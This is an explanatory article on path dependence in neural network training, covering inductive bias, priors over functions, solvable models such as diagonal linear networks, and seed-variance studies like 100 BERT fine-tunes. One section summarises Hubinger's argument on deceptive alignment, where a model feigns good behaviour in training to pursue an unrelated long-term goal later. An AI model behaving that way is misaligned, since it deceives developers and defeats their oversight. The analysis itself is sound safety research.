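# Path dependence of neural network training across random seeds and data orderings

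## What arguments from a single inductive bias assume about training

Path dependence in neural network training is the degree to which the final model's behaviour depends on the details and order of training. Two networks with the same architecture can train on the same data and perform equally well on it, yet behave differently on inputs unlike that data. Many arguments about what future AI systems will be like do not account for this possibility. They assume that a trained network is a draw from a single distribution, fixed in advance by the architecture, training method and data.

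A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Given an image or a stretch of text, it returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs good. Engineers first choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples lie from the right answers. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly that way. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. With θ for the parameters, η for the step size and L_B for the loss on batch B, one step is

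θ_new = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

Training usually starts from random parameter values, called the initialisation, and presents the examples in a randomly shuffled sequence, called the data order. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, and it yields one model. Repeating the procedure with a new seed almost always produces different final parameters.

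The order of training batches can matter because the gradient for each batch depends on the parameters when that batch arrives. A step on batch A and then batch B therefore generally leads to different parameters than a step on B and then A. Common optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a batch continues to affect later steps. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), these averages extend over tens to hundreds of steps. The survey adds that two runs from the same initialisation can converge to functionally different solutions if their data orders differ.

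Training data leave open nearly all of what a network could learn, because a vast number of functions fit them equally well, just as many curves pass through three points on a graph. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) counts these functions for a task with two possible labels by identifying each function with the labels it gives to a set of held-out test inputs. For 100 test inputs there are 2^100 such functions, roughly 10^30, and every one of them is compatible with a perfect score on the training set. Most would be no more accurate on the test inputs than random guessing. A network's limited capacity does not rule these out, since networks can also reach zero training error on images with randomised labels. Yet trained networks mostly generalise well. The inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data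 equally well.

The term "inductive bias" covers more than architecture. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. If the colours are then swapped, the network can classify by colour or by shape, both of which worked perfectly in training. According to Hubinger, networks always go by colour. In the comments on Hubinger's talk, the researcher Alex Turner suggested another explanation for results of this sort. Image pipelines crop the training pictures at random, which destroys shape and leaves texture, and networks trained on gentler crops do learn shape. If this is right, the apparent preference of networks came from one stage of the training pipeline.

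### From a prior to the odds of each model

The cleanest version of the argument from a single bias uses Bayes' rule. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that an untrained network computes the function f when its parameters are drawn at random from the initialisation distribution. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so P(f) measures the share of parameter space that computes f, weighted by how likely the initialisation is to draw those parameters.

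Now bring in the training data S. Let P(S|f) equal 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. Bayes' rule gives

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. P(S) is the same whichever function one asks about. So for two functions f and g that both fit the data,

P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g)

The training data rule out functions that don't fit them and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If f and g both fit the data, and f had a prior of one in a million and g one in a billion, f is a thousand times more likely than g both before and after training. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random networks until one makes no errors on the training set.

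Nobody trains a large network that way, so Mingard and colleagues define a second quantity, P_OPT(f|S). This is the probability that a real optimiser ends at f when it starts from a random initialisation and trains until the network makes no errors on S. They estimate it by training the same network ten thousand to a million times and counting how often each function appears. Batch order, step size and everything else that happens during training can affect P_OPT(f|S) but not P(f|S). On small classifiers they found the two quantities closely correlated, which is the main evidence for reasoning from the prior.

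The fixed-distribution assumption is needed to get from the second quantity to the first, or to a looser stand-in for the first. People making arguments about advanced AI cannot compute P(f), so they assume that a static property of finished solutions, such as simplicity or the number of models of a given type, determines the odds.

This form of argument is still in use. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict an AI system's motivations from an implicit prior over motivations and from how well the behaviour each motivation produces would fare under training. They liken the result to a sample from a posterior. They write that the model will not help much if a system's final motivations generally depend on particular episodes early in training. For example, a system might be caught cheating in one way early on, and be penalised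 enough that it never tries a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies Bayesian language to post-training, the stages that turn a language model into an assistant after pretraining on text prediction. On this account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over characters, and each post-training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. The distribution describes which character a single trained network will enact in a given conversation. The account could be accurate for every network and still leave open whether two runs of the same post-training would arrive at the same distribution, a question that arguments about what training will produce also need to answer.

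### Three claims about repeated training

People who say that training "has an inductive bias towards X" may mean quite different things.

(a) All runs reach essentially the same model.

(b) Runs vary, but their odds follow from static properties of the solutions.

(c) The odds can be found only by following training step by step.

Differences between seeds refute (a) but not (b), because repeated draws from one posterior also differ. Suppose P(f|S) is 0.7 for one solution and 0.3 for another. Ten runs that sampled this posterior perfectly would have less than a 3% chance of all reaching the same solution. For those ten runs, (b) predicts about seven with the first solution and three with the second.

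In a 2022 talk, Hubinger argued that the path of training matters, citing several results in which the same training procedure produced models that generalised differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, replied that these results do show that initial parameters matter, but that they seem compatible with the findings of Mingard and colleagues, which Hubinger treats as the paradigm of training in which the path does not matter. Carlsmith prefers to ask separately whether a new initialisation changes the result, whether a slightly different training procedure changes it, and whether it matters that SGD has to build a model in some order instead of jumping straight to the final one.

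The answer to the last of these questions can be yes even when every run agrees. Carlsmith gives the example of evolution, which plausibly has trouble reaching some designs, such as wheels, because each intermediate stage has to work. Evolution could therefore fail to produce wheels on every rerun, and a ranking of finished organisms by merit would still predict that outcome badly. So agreement between seeds is good evidence for (a) but weak evidence that any static property explains the agreement.

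Once the architecture, data, optimiser, schedule and method of drawing seeds are fixed, training samples from some distribution P_OPT(f|S), as any fully specified random procedure does. A defender of (b) can easily retreat to the claim that such a distribution exists, but nobody disputes that. The dispute is over whether anyone can know the distribution without following the training path, and whether it stays the same when the data order or training schedule changes. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis make a parallel point about single steps. The next update depends on history if one looks only at the current parameters and batch, but that dependence can disappear when the description also includes details such as the optimiser's running averages and the state of the shuffle. Whether a process counts as having a memory therefore depends on how much of its state is tracked.

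The second half of the dispute suggests a test, because P(f|S) has no term for order or schedule. A researcher can change only the order or the schedule while keeping the architecture, the data set and the initialisation distribution fixed. If the frequencies of the outcomes shift, no single P(f|S) describes both conditions. The researcher can always assign each schedule its own distribution, but must then explain how the schedule determines it.

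That may not require following every step. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small image classifier from random initial parameters at different overall scales. Under plain SGD with a small step size, networks at every scale fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, yet average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely narrowed the gap. Under a well-tuned recipe, which included larger steps and a penalty on large parameters, the gap disappeared. The starting distribution's effect on the finished network therefore depended on the recipe, and a prior computed from untrained networks cannot reflect that dependence. This still falls short of (c). Das and colleagues track how the initialisation's influence fades using short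 sums over the schedule, such as the sum of squared step sizes divided by the batch size, which can be computed before training begins. Their result also concerns average accuracy across initialisation scales, a coarser measure than the probabilities of particular functions.

Working out the bias of gradient descent sometimes requires following the training trajectory. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (2026) proves that, for one model and one data set, a quantity needed to work out this bias exactly doubles when training starts in one region of parameter space instead of another. The proof relies on a close analysis of the trajectory. It shows only that such a case exists, using a constructed example, and the paper adds that trajectory analysis is not always necessary.

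### Deceptive alignment under high and low path dependence

Hubinger's argument from August 2022 depends on these distinctions more than any other safety argument does. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal it has. Such a model acts the same as a sincerely aligned one throughout training, so the inductive bias determines which one appears. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes the same point about motivations in general, which can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different behaviour in deployment.

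Hubinger did not think anyone understood inductive biases well enough to determine directly which kind of model training would produce, and so made the argument twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low. If path dependence is high, different runs can converge to very different models, and the outcome depends on which model is easiest to reach. If it is low, all runs converge to essentially the same simple solution, and the outcome depends on which solution is simplest. Both versions assume training so varied and demanding that any model that does well must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model meet that condition. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' objective as its own goal. A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of doing whatever the developers want, and works out what that is. A *deceptively aligned* model has an unrelated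 goal and complies to get through training.

The high path dependence case compares routes by how much each step improves performance and how many difficult steps there are. All three routes start from a model with proxies, crude goals that happen to correlate with the right one. Hubinger's example is a video game agent that should fetch a coin but learns to go right, because the coin is always at the right-hand edge of the screen.

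To reach internal alignment, gradient descent must perfect the model's proxies before the model understands its training process. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge of the world both have diminishing returns, so the two should advance together. And for hard tasks, most of the early gains come from knowledge. A very simple objective, such as predicting text, might be an exception.

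The corrigible route avoids that timing problem. Knowledge and proxies improve together until the model's knowledge captures the objective better than its proxies do. Gradient descent then replaces the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge of the objective. This pointer is hard to get right. For example, a duckling identifies its mother as the first thing it sees, which fails if a human raises it. Each such error lowers performance and requires another correction, so the route is long.

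The deceptive route begins in the same way, but the last step is a single change. Gradient descent extends the proxies in time, so that the model pursues coins indefinitely rather than only in the current game. A model with a long-term goal and a good understanding of training can infer that it should perform well now and pursue coins later. Everything it knows about the developers' wishes then improves its score immediately, with no pointer to correct. After that, the score no longer depends on what the goal is, so only regularisation could lead gradient descent to change it. Hubinger concludes that this is the shortest and steepest of the three routes.

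In the low path dependence case, models are compared by two static properties, simplicity and speed, rather than by the routes training could take to them. The first simplicity argument is that there is roughly one way to have exactly the developers' objective, several ways to point to it, and a huge number of long-term goals that would motivate pretence. The second divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal. All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning, so the comparison depends on how much it takes to specify the goal. The internally aligned model needs the entire training objective, while the corrigible model needs the simplest pointer that always picks out the right thing. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, and that goal's complexity does not increase as the training objective becomes more complicated.

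A bias towards minimal computation would work against deception, since a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should comply. Hubinger expects this to help little. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data had the worst test performance, and infers that developers who want good generalisation will move away from such a bias. He concludes that deception is favoured in this world too.

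In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Replying to a question in the comments, he said the path-independent analysis was easier and more robust than the path-dependent one. Other commenters disputed particular steps in the argument, including the claim that making a goal long-term is a small change.

The agreement between Hubinger's high and low path dependence cases supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because the two arguments share assumptions. Both assume that the model fully understands what its developers want, so both fail if training never reaches that point. Both also rely on the fact that a deceptive model can have almost any goal. In the high path dependence case, this means gradient descent doesn't have to fix the model's proxies, and in the low path dependence case, it means there are many possible deceptive models. Hubinger also describes the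 low path dependence world as one in which every run arrives at the same generalisation, but the sampling evidence he cites supports only the weaker claim that training finds each function with a probability similar to its probability under random sampling. If only the weaker claim holds, counting deceptive models would give a probability of deception for each run, and different seeds could give different results.

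The distinction also has practical consequences, whether or not one accepts the conclusion. Hubinger argues that if the training path matters, developers could inspect a model while it has only crude proxies and is not yet deceptive, and steer it from there.

### The separate properties behind the term

Eleven days later, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details and dynamics of training, the definition used at the start of this section. They then divided it into eight properties. In the table, a circuit is a group of connected units in a network that together carry out part of the task.

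| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | If only the seed changes, how much do the final models differ in generalisation and in their internals? |
| Sensitivity to small changes of set-up | Would two laboratories with the same broad approach and different details get similar models? |
| Distinct clusters | When runs differ, do they fall into a few discrete types or spread along a continuum? |
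| Stability of clusters | Does a run stay in the type it enters early, and return to it after a small nudge? |
| Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can an inspector pause a run halfway and tell how it will turn out? |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | How far does a small amount of special training, early on, change the final model? |
| Survival of circuits | Do circuits from early training last, or do later ones replace them? |
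| Closed-form inductive bias | Can one compare two finished solutions by inspection and say which is likelier? |

The last row separates (b) from (c). Hebbar and Hubinger's example of a closed form is a rule that counts the parts and connections in each of two candidate circuits and assigns a higher probability to the smaller one. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated, provided it depends only on the finished circuits. Without a closed form, one would need a rule for which circuits appear in the first tenth of training, another for the second tenth that takes the existing circuits as input, and so on until training ends.

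They also sketch how such a dependence could arise. Suppose feature A makes feature C easy to learn, feature B does the same for D, and C and D exclude each other. Then whether the model learns A or B first determines whether it ends up with C or D. Once a feature handles a set of examples, the loss on them is small and so is the gradient, so a rival way of handling them may never develop. If C went with corrigibility and D with deception, an inspector who found D late in training could treat it as reliable evidence of deception. But in another sketch, a feature E arrives near the end of training and eliminates both C and D, along with any safety property that had seemed secure.

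Hebbar and Hubinger grouped the eight properties under one name because they guessed that the properties go together, though they said they had no proof. They also suggested a "general factor" of path dependence across tasks and architectures. Carlsmith thought the grouping made things less clear, and this objection seems right. For example, large variance across seeds is compatible with a closed form, as the posterior of 0.7 and 0.3 shows. A comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post adds that path dependence probably differs between training processes, and that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

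A single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that two kinds of consistency trade off against each other, and Hebbar and Hubinger themselves were not sure that this is true. Consistency over time means that the model at the midpoint of a run predicts the model at its end. Consistency between runs means that the result of one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings.

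Hubinger had already acknowledged, in answer to a question at the talk, that a process might have both. It might also have neither. If circuits reorganise late in training and the result varies with the seed, a developer learns little about the finished model by inspecting it halfway through, or about the next run by studying the previous one.

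## Solvable models in which initialisation and data order change the result

A few models are small enough for their entire training to be calculated by hand. They show exactly where the starting point and data order affect the result, and when that influence disappears.

### Two steps in opposite orders

Take one step of plain gradient descent on batch A and then one on batch B, starting from parameters θ. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batch losses at θ. Let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each gradient changes as the parameters move. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg_A. When batch B arrives, its gradient is therefore no longer g_B but roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A. Adding the two steps gives

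θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

The opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged, so the two end points differ by

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that the error in this formula is at most a constant times η³ if the steps are small and the Hessians do not change too abruptly near θ.

Halving the step size quarters the gap, so a single swap has very little effect. The effect of data order over a run depends on how the gaps add up. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that under random shuffling the H_B g_A terms point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the order has a consistent structure, the terms can line up, and their sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

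Sweeney also tested how many steps ahead the formula stays accurate. He used the gradients and Hessians at the start to predict which of two orders of fine-tuning data would leave a language model with the lower loss on a third data set. In instruction-tuning trials, he was right 98.1% of the time with one step on each data set and 73.1% of the time with twenty steps on each, where guessing would give 50%. These trials trained only about 1–2% of each model's parameters. The formula describes short stretches of training well, but a full run is far longer.

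The η² rule also depends on the optimiser. With momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, the gap between two orders is generally proportional to η. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, attributes this to how long each gradient stays in the average. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, after two steps the first gradient has contributed to the updates with total weight 0.19 and the second with weight 0.10, and swapping the batches swaps these weights. To check the exponents, Sweeney replayed the same batches in many orders from one saved state. The variance between orders grew as η⁴ for plain SGD and as η² for momentum, which correspond to gaps proportional to η² and η.

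Most of the extra effect, however, is temporary. A gradient from long before the measurement has contributed almost its full weight, wherever it came in the order. A gradient's influence on an average that retains 90% of its value at each step halves about every 6.6 steps, according to a formula from Sevetlidis and Pavlidis. The first-order effect therefore comes mainly from the last few dozen batches.

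Further training can erase an order effect. Suppose the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and has a single minimum. With a small enough step size, each full-batch update near the minimum is a contraction, which brings any two parameter settings closer together by at least a fixed factor. Two runs separated by an early swap in data order then converge to the same point. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, show that the step size must be below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

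Small batches complicate this because each batch may have its own minimum. At a constant learning rate, SGD then generally keeps moving among a range of positions, and the latest batches determine where it stops. In an extreme example from Dherin and colleagues, each of two batches sends the parameters straight to its own minimum, so the run ends at the minimum of whichever batch came last. Lowering the learning rate over time removes this dependence on the latest batches. The dependence also disappears if some parameter setting fits every batch perfectly, because all the gradients are zero there.

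Neither remedy helps if the loss has many minima. When the data leave some combination of parameters undetermined, the perfect solutions form a line or a surface, and the gradient does not bring two runs closer together along it.

### Two features and one training example

Consider a model that adds up two input features,

f(x) = w_A x_A + w_B x_B

where A and B now label features, not batches. Instead of adjusting the weights directly, training adjusts two parameters a and b, with w_A = a² and w_B = b². The squares give this tiny model one property of a deep network, that its effective weights are products of parameters. The loss is ½(y − f(x))² for target y, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitesimal.

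Write r = y − f(x) for the remaining error. Gradient flow changes a at the rate 2r x_A a. Because w_A is the square of a, its logarithm changes at twice the percentage rate of a, and the same holds for b:

d(ln w_A)/dt = 4r x_A  and  d(ln w_B)/dt = 4r x_B

Each weight therefore grows like money at compound interest, with an interest rate proportional to its input.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 1. Both weights then grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio w_A/w_B never changes. A run that starts at weights (0.01, 0.0025) has a ratio of four to one and ends at (0.8, 0.2), where the weights add up to 1. A run from the swapped start ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both models fit the training data perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.8 and the second 0.2. Further training changes neither model, because the error is zero and the gradient is therefore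 zero too. Even weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, would preserve the ratio, since it shrinks a and b by the same percentage.

The squares are responsible for the size of the disagreement. If training adjusted the weights directly, each would gain the same amount, and the two runs would end at about (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The initial difference of 0.0075 would survive without growing. In general, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, linear regression under gradient flow ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. The squared model also ends at the nearest perfect fit, but with a measure of distance that depends on ratios. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, state the theorem. For this model the distance from the start u to a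 solution w is

D(w, u) = ¼ Σ [w_i ln(w_i/u_i) − w_i + u_i]

A small absolute difference between two tiny starting weights can be a large ratio, and under this measure the ratio is what counts.

Such disagreement between runs is consistent with the fixed-distribution assumption. Suppose each seed draws a and b from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The training loss depends only on a² + b², so gradient flow moves (a, b) straight towards or away from the origin until it reaches the circle a² + b² = 1. Every direction is equally likely at the start, so it is also equally likely at the end. Drawing random parameters and keeping only those that fit the example would also make every direction on that circle equally likely. Gradient flow therefore matches the posterior P(f|S) exactly here, even though about 59% of runs put at least four fifths of the total weight on one feature, half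 of them favouring A and half B.

### Two examples in two orders

Data order can affect the result only when there are at least two training examples. Suppose the input P is (1.2, 0.8) and the input Q is (0.8, 1.2), both with target 1, and both weights start at 0.0001. Training uses P until the model fits it, then Q until the model fits that.

During training on P, ln w_A grows one and a half times as fast as ln w_B. The weights have to grow thousands of times over before the model fits P, so this difference compounds until w_A is about twenty times w_B, with weights of about (0.807, 0.040). During training on Q, ln w_B grows one and a half times as fast as ln w_A. But the model already outputs 0.69 on Q, so the remaining error is small and the weights grow much less. Weight A grows by a further factor of 1.42 and weight B by 1.70, and the run ends near (1.15, 0.07). Training in the opposite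 order ends near (0.07, 1.15). On the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1.15 and the second 0.07.

Hebbar and Hubinger sketched this mechanism for circuits, and it also occurs in the two-feature model. At the tiny starting weights, the error on both examples is close to 1 and hardly changes, so a step on P and a step on Q nearly commute. Order starts to matter once learning one example reduces the error on the other. At weights (0.25, 0.25) and a step size of 0.1, the formula for non-commuting steps predicts that parameter a will be 0.0038 larger after P then Q than after Q then P. The actual difference is 0.0040.

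Unlike the two runs on a single example, these runs have not finished learning. After fitting Q, the first run's model outputs 1.43 on P, where the target is 1. Only the weights (0.5, 0.5) fit both examples. Both runs approach these weights if training keeps alternating between P and Q, but progress is slow at first, and a second fit of P brings the first run only to about (0.80, 0.05).

When there are more features than examples, many solutions fit the data perfectly. Under gradient flow, the initial weights determine which of them training reaches, and the data order affects only the path. This is because training in any order changes the logarithms of the weights by a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and such changes can lead to only one perfect fit from a given start.

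Finite steps break this rule. A single step of size η multiplies w_A by (1 + 2ηr x_A)², which changes its logarithm by approximately

4ηr x_A − 4η²r²x_A²

The first term is the one from gradient flow. The second depends on the square of the error, so positive and negative errors do not cancel, and its total over a run depends on how large the errors were along the way. The path training takes can therefore affect which perfect solution it reaches.

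### Diagonal linear networks

The diagonal linear network generalises the two-feature model. Each input feature has its own chain of weights, one per layer, and the product of these weights is the feature's effective weight β_i. The network outputs the sum of β_i x_i. To allow negative effective weights, the usual two-layer version sets β_i = w₊,i² − w₋,i² and starts both parameters at the same value α_i. The squares then cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input, whatever α is.

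Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the scale α nevertheless controls what the network learns. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, write the result as follows. Among all the β that fit the training data perfectly, gradient flow selects the one with the smallest value of

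φ_α(β) = ¼ Σ [β_i arcsinh(β_i / 2α_i²) − √(β_i² + 4α_i⁴)]

When α is very small, minimising φ_α amounts to minimising the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), which favours solutions that use few features. Researchers call this the rich regime. When α is very large, minimising φ_α amounts to minimising the sum of the squared weights, which spreads the weight over many features. In this kernel or lazy regime, the parameters barely change during training and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. If P were the only training example, the solution would approach about (0.83, 0) as α shrinks towards zero and about (0.58, 0.38) as α grows.

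For a fixed α, φ_α is a closed-form inductive bias in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense. But using it requires knowing α, which can't be determined from the functions that untrained networks compute. Two networks with different values of α can compute the same function before training, train on the same data and end up computing different functions.

The relative magnitude of the layers at initialisation matters as well as the overall scale, α. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) considers networks whose two layers start at different magnitudes and measures the imbalance by a number s, which is zero for balanced layers. A quantity proportional to α(1 + s²)/(1 − s²) determines the regime. At s = 0.9, the imbalance has the same effect as making α about 9.5 times larger. A network with small but unbalanced initial weights can therefore end up in the kernel regime.

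According to *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), a network with infinitesimal initial weights reaches a sparse solution, the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, by moving from one saddle point of the loss to the next. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Pesme and colleagues note that training takes longer when the initial weights are smaller, because zero is itself a saddle point.

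All these results use squared loss, which lets training stop once the fit is perfect. Classification usually uses logistic loss, which falls towards zero without reaching it, so the parameters keep moving. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that training forever then leads to the rich regime from any starting scale. In practice, training may stop before the effect of the starting scale disappears. Vardi notes that if training stops at a fixed accuracy, such as a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, and the initial scale is large relative to that accuracy, the solution still has the bias of the kernel regime.

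### A bias that depends on the run's own losses

Gradient flow leaves out the random choice of batches. Pesme and colleagues put it back with stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time model of SGD that adds noise with the same structure as batch noise. They prove that, for a small enough step size γ and with high probability, training converges to a perfect fit. That solution again minimises φ, but with an effective scale in place of α:

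α∞ = α exp(−2γ diag(XᵀX/n) ∫ L dt)

Here X is the table of training inputs, with one row for each of the n examples, and the diagonal of XᵀX/n gives the average square of each feature. The integral is the area under the run's loss curve over all of training. The more slowly the loss falls, the smaller α∞ becomes and the sparser the solution.

The exponent in α∞ comes from the same squared-error term as in the two-feature model. For an input x with error r, an SGD step multiplies one of the two parameters for feature i by 1 + γr x_i and the other by 1 − γr x_i. Gradient flow would conserve the product of the two parameters, which starts at α_i², but a finite step multiplies it by 1 − γ²r²x_i², which is less than 1 whether the error is positive or negative. Pesme and colleagues define L as a quarter of the mean squared error, so r² is 4L on average. Substituting that average and adding up the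 shrinkage over the run gives the exponent.

They tested the theory on a problem with 40 examples and 100 features, only five of which affected the target. Two SGD runs from α = 0.1 used different random sequences of examples and reached different solutions. The run with the larger area under its loss curve had the lower validation loss. In a second experiment, they calculated α∞ from a finished SGD run and started full-batch gradient descent from that scale. Gradient descent reached approximately the same solution as SGD had from the original scale.

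This result partly contradicts the fixed-distribution assumption, because no single ranking of solutions by φ covers all runs. The ranking depends on the area under the loss curve, which is random and unknown until the run ends. The result also partly supports the assumption, because the random history affects the final solution only through this area. Pesme and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the area in terms of the data and the initial scale.

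Path dependence also occurs without the continuous-time approximation. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut analyse gradient descent and SGD with finite steps on diagonal networks of any depth. They too find that training selects the solution as if it had started from a perturbed initialisation, and that the perturbation depends on the step sizes and the full trajectory. Their bound on the perturbation shrinks in proportion to the step size.

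### Shuffling and the average over orders

Practical training usually shuffles the data once per epoch and goes through every example before repeating any, which is called sampling without replacement. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) compares an epoch of this kind with the same number of full-batch steps. For a fixed sequence of batches, the two end points differ by a sum of terms that depends on the order. With two batches, the order-dependent term is η²H_B g_A, which also appears at the start of this section.

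Averaging over the orders turns the deviation into something simpler. For two batches, one can split the result of the order A, B into three parts:

θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + (η²/2)∇(g_A · g_B) + (η²/2)(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The order B, A gives the same expression with the sign of the last part reversed, so that part cancels when the two orders are averaged. The part before it remains and pushes the parameters towards places where the gradients of the two batches agree. Beneventano derives the general version, in which shuffled SGD behaves on average as if the loss included a penalty, or regulariser, on the variation of gradients across the data set. The penalty arises because a batch used now cannot come up again until the next epoch, so SGD that draws each batch independently has no such average push.

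Beneventano's regulariser comes from averaging over permutations of the data, although LeDoux describes it as specific to each permutation. The deviation depends on the order, and it becomes the gradient of a penalty only after averaging removes that dependence. In the two-batch case, the part that averaging removes is generally not the gradient of any penalty. The regulariser is therefore a fixed consequence of the shuffling policy, and a theory that ignores individual orders could include it. Different shuffles lead to different results because of the order-specific part that averaging removes.

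Beneventano's analysis is also local. It covers at most one epoch at a time and assumes the parameters move little during it. The analysis implies that shuffled SGD crosses flat regions of the loss differently from SGD with independent batches, but Beneventano notes that the two may still reach the same minima.

### From solvable models to large networks

The two-feature model shows that gradient descent can turn a tiny initial difference into a large and permanent difference in behaviour. It cannot show how often this happens in a large network. Its data were chosen so that they did not settle the choice between A and B. Its order effect required fitting each example completely before moving to the next, whereas ordinary training mixes its batches far more finely. However, if a run uses each example only once, there are no repeated passes in which an early order effect could fade.

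Diagonal networks also only learn weights for features that are given, whereas large networks learn the features themselves. φ_α does not indicate which features a large network will learn or whether two runs will learn the same ones.

The exact analysis fails soon after the models become nonlinear. A ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi reports that even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared loss, no non-trivial function of the weights ranks solutions as φ_α does for diagonal networks. Gradient flow from zero still finds a solution whose ℓ2 norm is at most twice the smallest possible. Exact rankings are therefore special to the models that theorists can solve, and their absence elsewhere does not by itself imply that runs will differ.

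The initialisation can also matter for longer in the solvable models than it does in practice. Weight decay preserves the initial ratio in the two-feature model, but the initial scale stopped influencing the image classifiers of Das and colleagues under a training recipe that included weight decay and larger steps.

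## Repeated training runs that differ only in their random seed

The solvable models show that seeds can matter. To measure how much they matter in practice, researchers train the same network many times, changing only the seed.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT (trained it further on a narrower task) 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

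On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, and about two thirds of the examples got the right label from every model.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. A model that relies on it will infer from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all pairs in which this shortcut fails, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

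Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so a model that scored near zero took the shortcut almost every time. Even the best models did only slightly better than guessing on the category as a whole, so none of them had mastered the syntax. Later work still separates the models that made some use of syntax from those that treated a sentence as a bag of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that these two groups almost match the groups formed by sorting the models by basin. The 100 models behaved fairly consistently on the other five main categories of HANS, so the seed mainly affected this one.

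McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract a weakly biased learner equally, and that more consistent results may require models with stronger inductive biases. They also describe earlier experiments on artificial tasks, including one in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data compatible with two different rules. Some kinds learned the same rule in every run, while others strongly preferred one rule in some runs and the second rule in others. The effect of the seed can therefore depend on the architecture, even when the data are equally ambiguous. The BERT runs showed that such variation also occurs with natural text that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

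In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found cases in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and other fields in which such models behaved differently when conditions changed. An engineer cannot tell these models apart by their scores on ordinary test data.

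### Lucky seeds on fresh data

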